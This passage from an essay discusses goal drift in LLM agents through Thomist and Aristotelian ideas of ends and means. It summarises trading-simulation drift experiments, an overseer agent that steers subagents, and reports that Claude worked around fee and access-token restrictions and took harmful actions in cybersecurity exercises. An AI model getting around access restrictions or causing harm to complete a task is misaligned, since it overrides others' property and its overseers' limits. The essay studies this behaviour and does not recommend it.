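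The researchers made sure each agent ended the profit phase with more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in profitable, high-emission stocks. They then measured two kinds of goal drift, or departure from the main goal. An agent drifts by action if it buys the wrong stocks or holds back money it should invest, and by inaction if it fails to sell the wrong stocks it already holds. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the agent with a run that had no profit phase. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run and 60 per cent after the profit phase, it scores 0.2 for drift by action.

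Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never drifted by action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All four drifted more after longer profit phases, and more by inaction than by action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly kept the old ones, although it had been instructed to sell them.

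Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Habit explains Haiku's behaviour better, because an agent that had come to want profit for its own sake would presumably have kept buying profitable stocks. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier messages with strings of nonsense, the models tended to continue producing nonsense, and the models most prone to this had generally drifted most. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The case resembles that of the rats in the maze, whose return to the old place could show either a goal or a habit.

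The evidence that the goal really changed is stronger for GPT-4o mini. In runs where messages from stakeholders also pushed for profit, when researchers asked the model what goal it was pursuing, it usually named one other than its assigned goal. But the messages may have caused this without the temporary goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, so that cutting emissions was temporary and profit was the main goal. The models consistently identified when to switch, and most then drifted very little. The exceptions, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it poorly.

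The models did worse when they inherited another agent's work. GPT-4o mini ran the simulation for 32 quarters under the temporary goal and ten more, then a newer model took over for ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. In a simulated emergency room with simpler choices, all but two of the models recovered fully.

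The emergency room case also shows the limits of drift as a measure. The agent's main goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the competing pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that treated the sickest first got a worse drift score, even though it would have chosen better by Aquinas's standard, on which extreme need can come before closer ties.

### An overseer for subgoals

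Agents can also lose sight of the main goal in ordinary work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed an actress's name to answer a question. Its first search found the name, but it ran three more searches on the same film before moving on. In a team of agents, a checker kept rejecting answers that were already good enough.

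Shen and colleagues added an overseer, a separate agent that watches the work and intervenes when a subgoal displaces the main goal. They trained it by comparing how tasks turned out with and without its interventions. On seven sets of questions, an untrained overseer raised scores by an average of 1.84 points, and a trained one raised them by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task. When it intervened as often as possible, scores rose by 17.11 points. In a team of five agents, an untrained overseer made the results worse, and a trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

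Of these systems, this one is closest to Aristotle's master art, which directs the arts beneath it. The checker also fits the exception McInerny made for geometry. A checker whose only goal was to finish the task would approve anything, so it needs its own standards for a correct answer. The overall goal should determine how long the checking continues.

But keeping an agent on its task isn't enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude needed data that lay behind a fee or an access token, and worked around the restriction. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Getting the data presumably served the task, so this wasn't goal drift, but no higher end, such as respect for other people's property, ruled out this way of serving it. In September, Anthropic had reported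 more serious incidents in which its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises but never stopped trying to solve the exercises.

Anthropic responded in October partly by restricting some kinds of internet access for its models during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). This is sensible, but it limits what the agent can reach without changing the agent's goals.

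### Building a subordinate end

For an agent's lower goals to stand in a Thomist order, the higher end would have to govern when and how the agent pursues them. It needn't think about the higher end at every step, any more than Aquinas's walker thinks about the destination. But it would have to notice when a lower goal threatened the higher one, and then change course. Some lower goals would also have to matter for themselves. The following situations separate the possibilities:

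| Situation | Mere means | Subordinate end | Independent end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower goal stops helping the main goal but does it no harm | Drops it | Still pursues it | Still pursues it |
| The lower goal threatens the main goal | Drops it | Drops it | May pursue it anyway |
| Two plans serve the main goal equally well, and one also achieves the lower goal | Indifferent | Chooses that plan | Chooses that plan |

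The trading experiments cover only the middle row, because high-emission stocks always conflicted with the goal of cutting emissions. The absence of drift shows that an agent can let go of a temporary goal, but not whether the agent ever valued that goal for its own sake.

A mere means is easy to build because it needs no reward of its own. The agent works out the value of the means from the main goal, and a potential-based bonus can speed up the learning. A subordinate end has to change what the agent does in at least some cases, so a potential-based bonus can't express it, because such a bonus doesn't change which behavior is optimal. The designer needs an ordinary bonus, like the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, and has to decide how large it should be and when it should count.

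Suppose an agent that answers emergency calls earns 100 points for getting help to the caller in time and 1 point for a polite greeting. If the greeting lowers the chance of timely help by half a percentage point, the agent gains 1 point and loses 0.5 on average, so it greets the caller and accepts an added one in 200 risk that help comes too late. A smaller bonus for the greeting lowers the risk the agent will accept but never removes it, as with the golfer who risked failing his family in order to play.

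Putting timely help lexically first would solve this problem for emergencies. But if the same agent also tells people when the library opens, and answering quickly always comes first, it will never say good morning, because that would delay the answer. People who answer telephones avoid this because they can tell which callers are in danger. McInerny's account likewise relies on someone who can judge when the higher good is at stake.

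A developer could tell a language-model agent in words how to order its goals, for example by instructing it to be courteous unless someone is in danger. Clear instructions help. When Arike and colleagues put the models under pressure to abandon a goal of maximizing profit, those given a plain statement of the goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and a more forceful prompt almost eliminated the drift. However, that prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore emissions completely. The agent kept to one end because it was told that nothing else mattered, which is closer to Rawls's picture of Loyola than to a hierarchy with subordinate ends.
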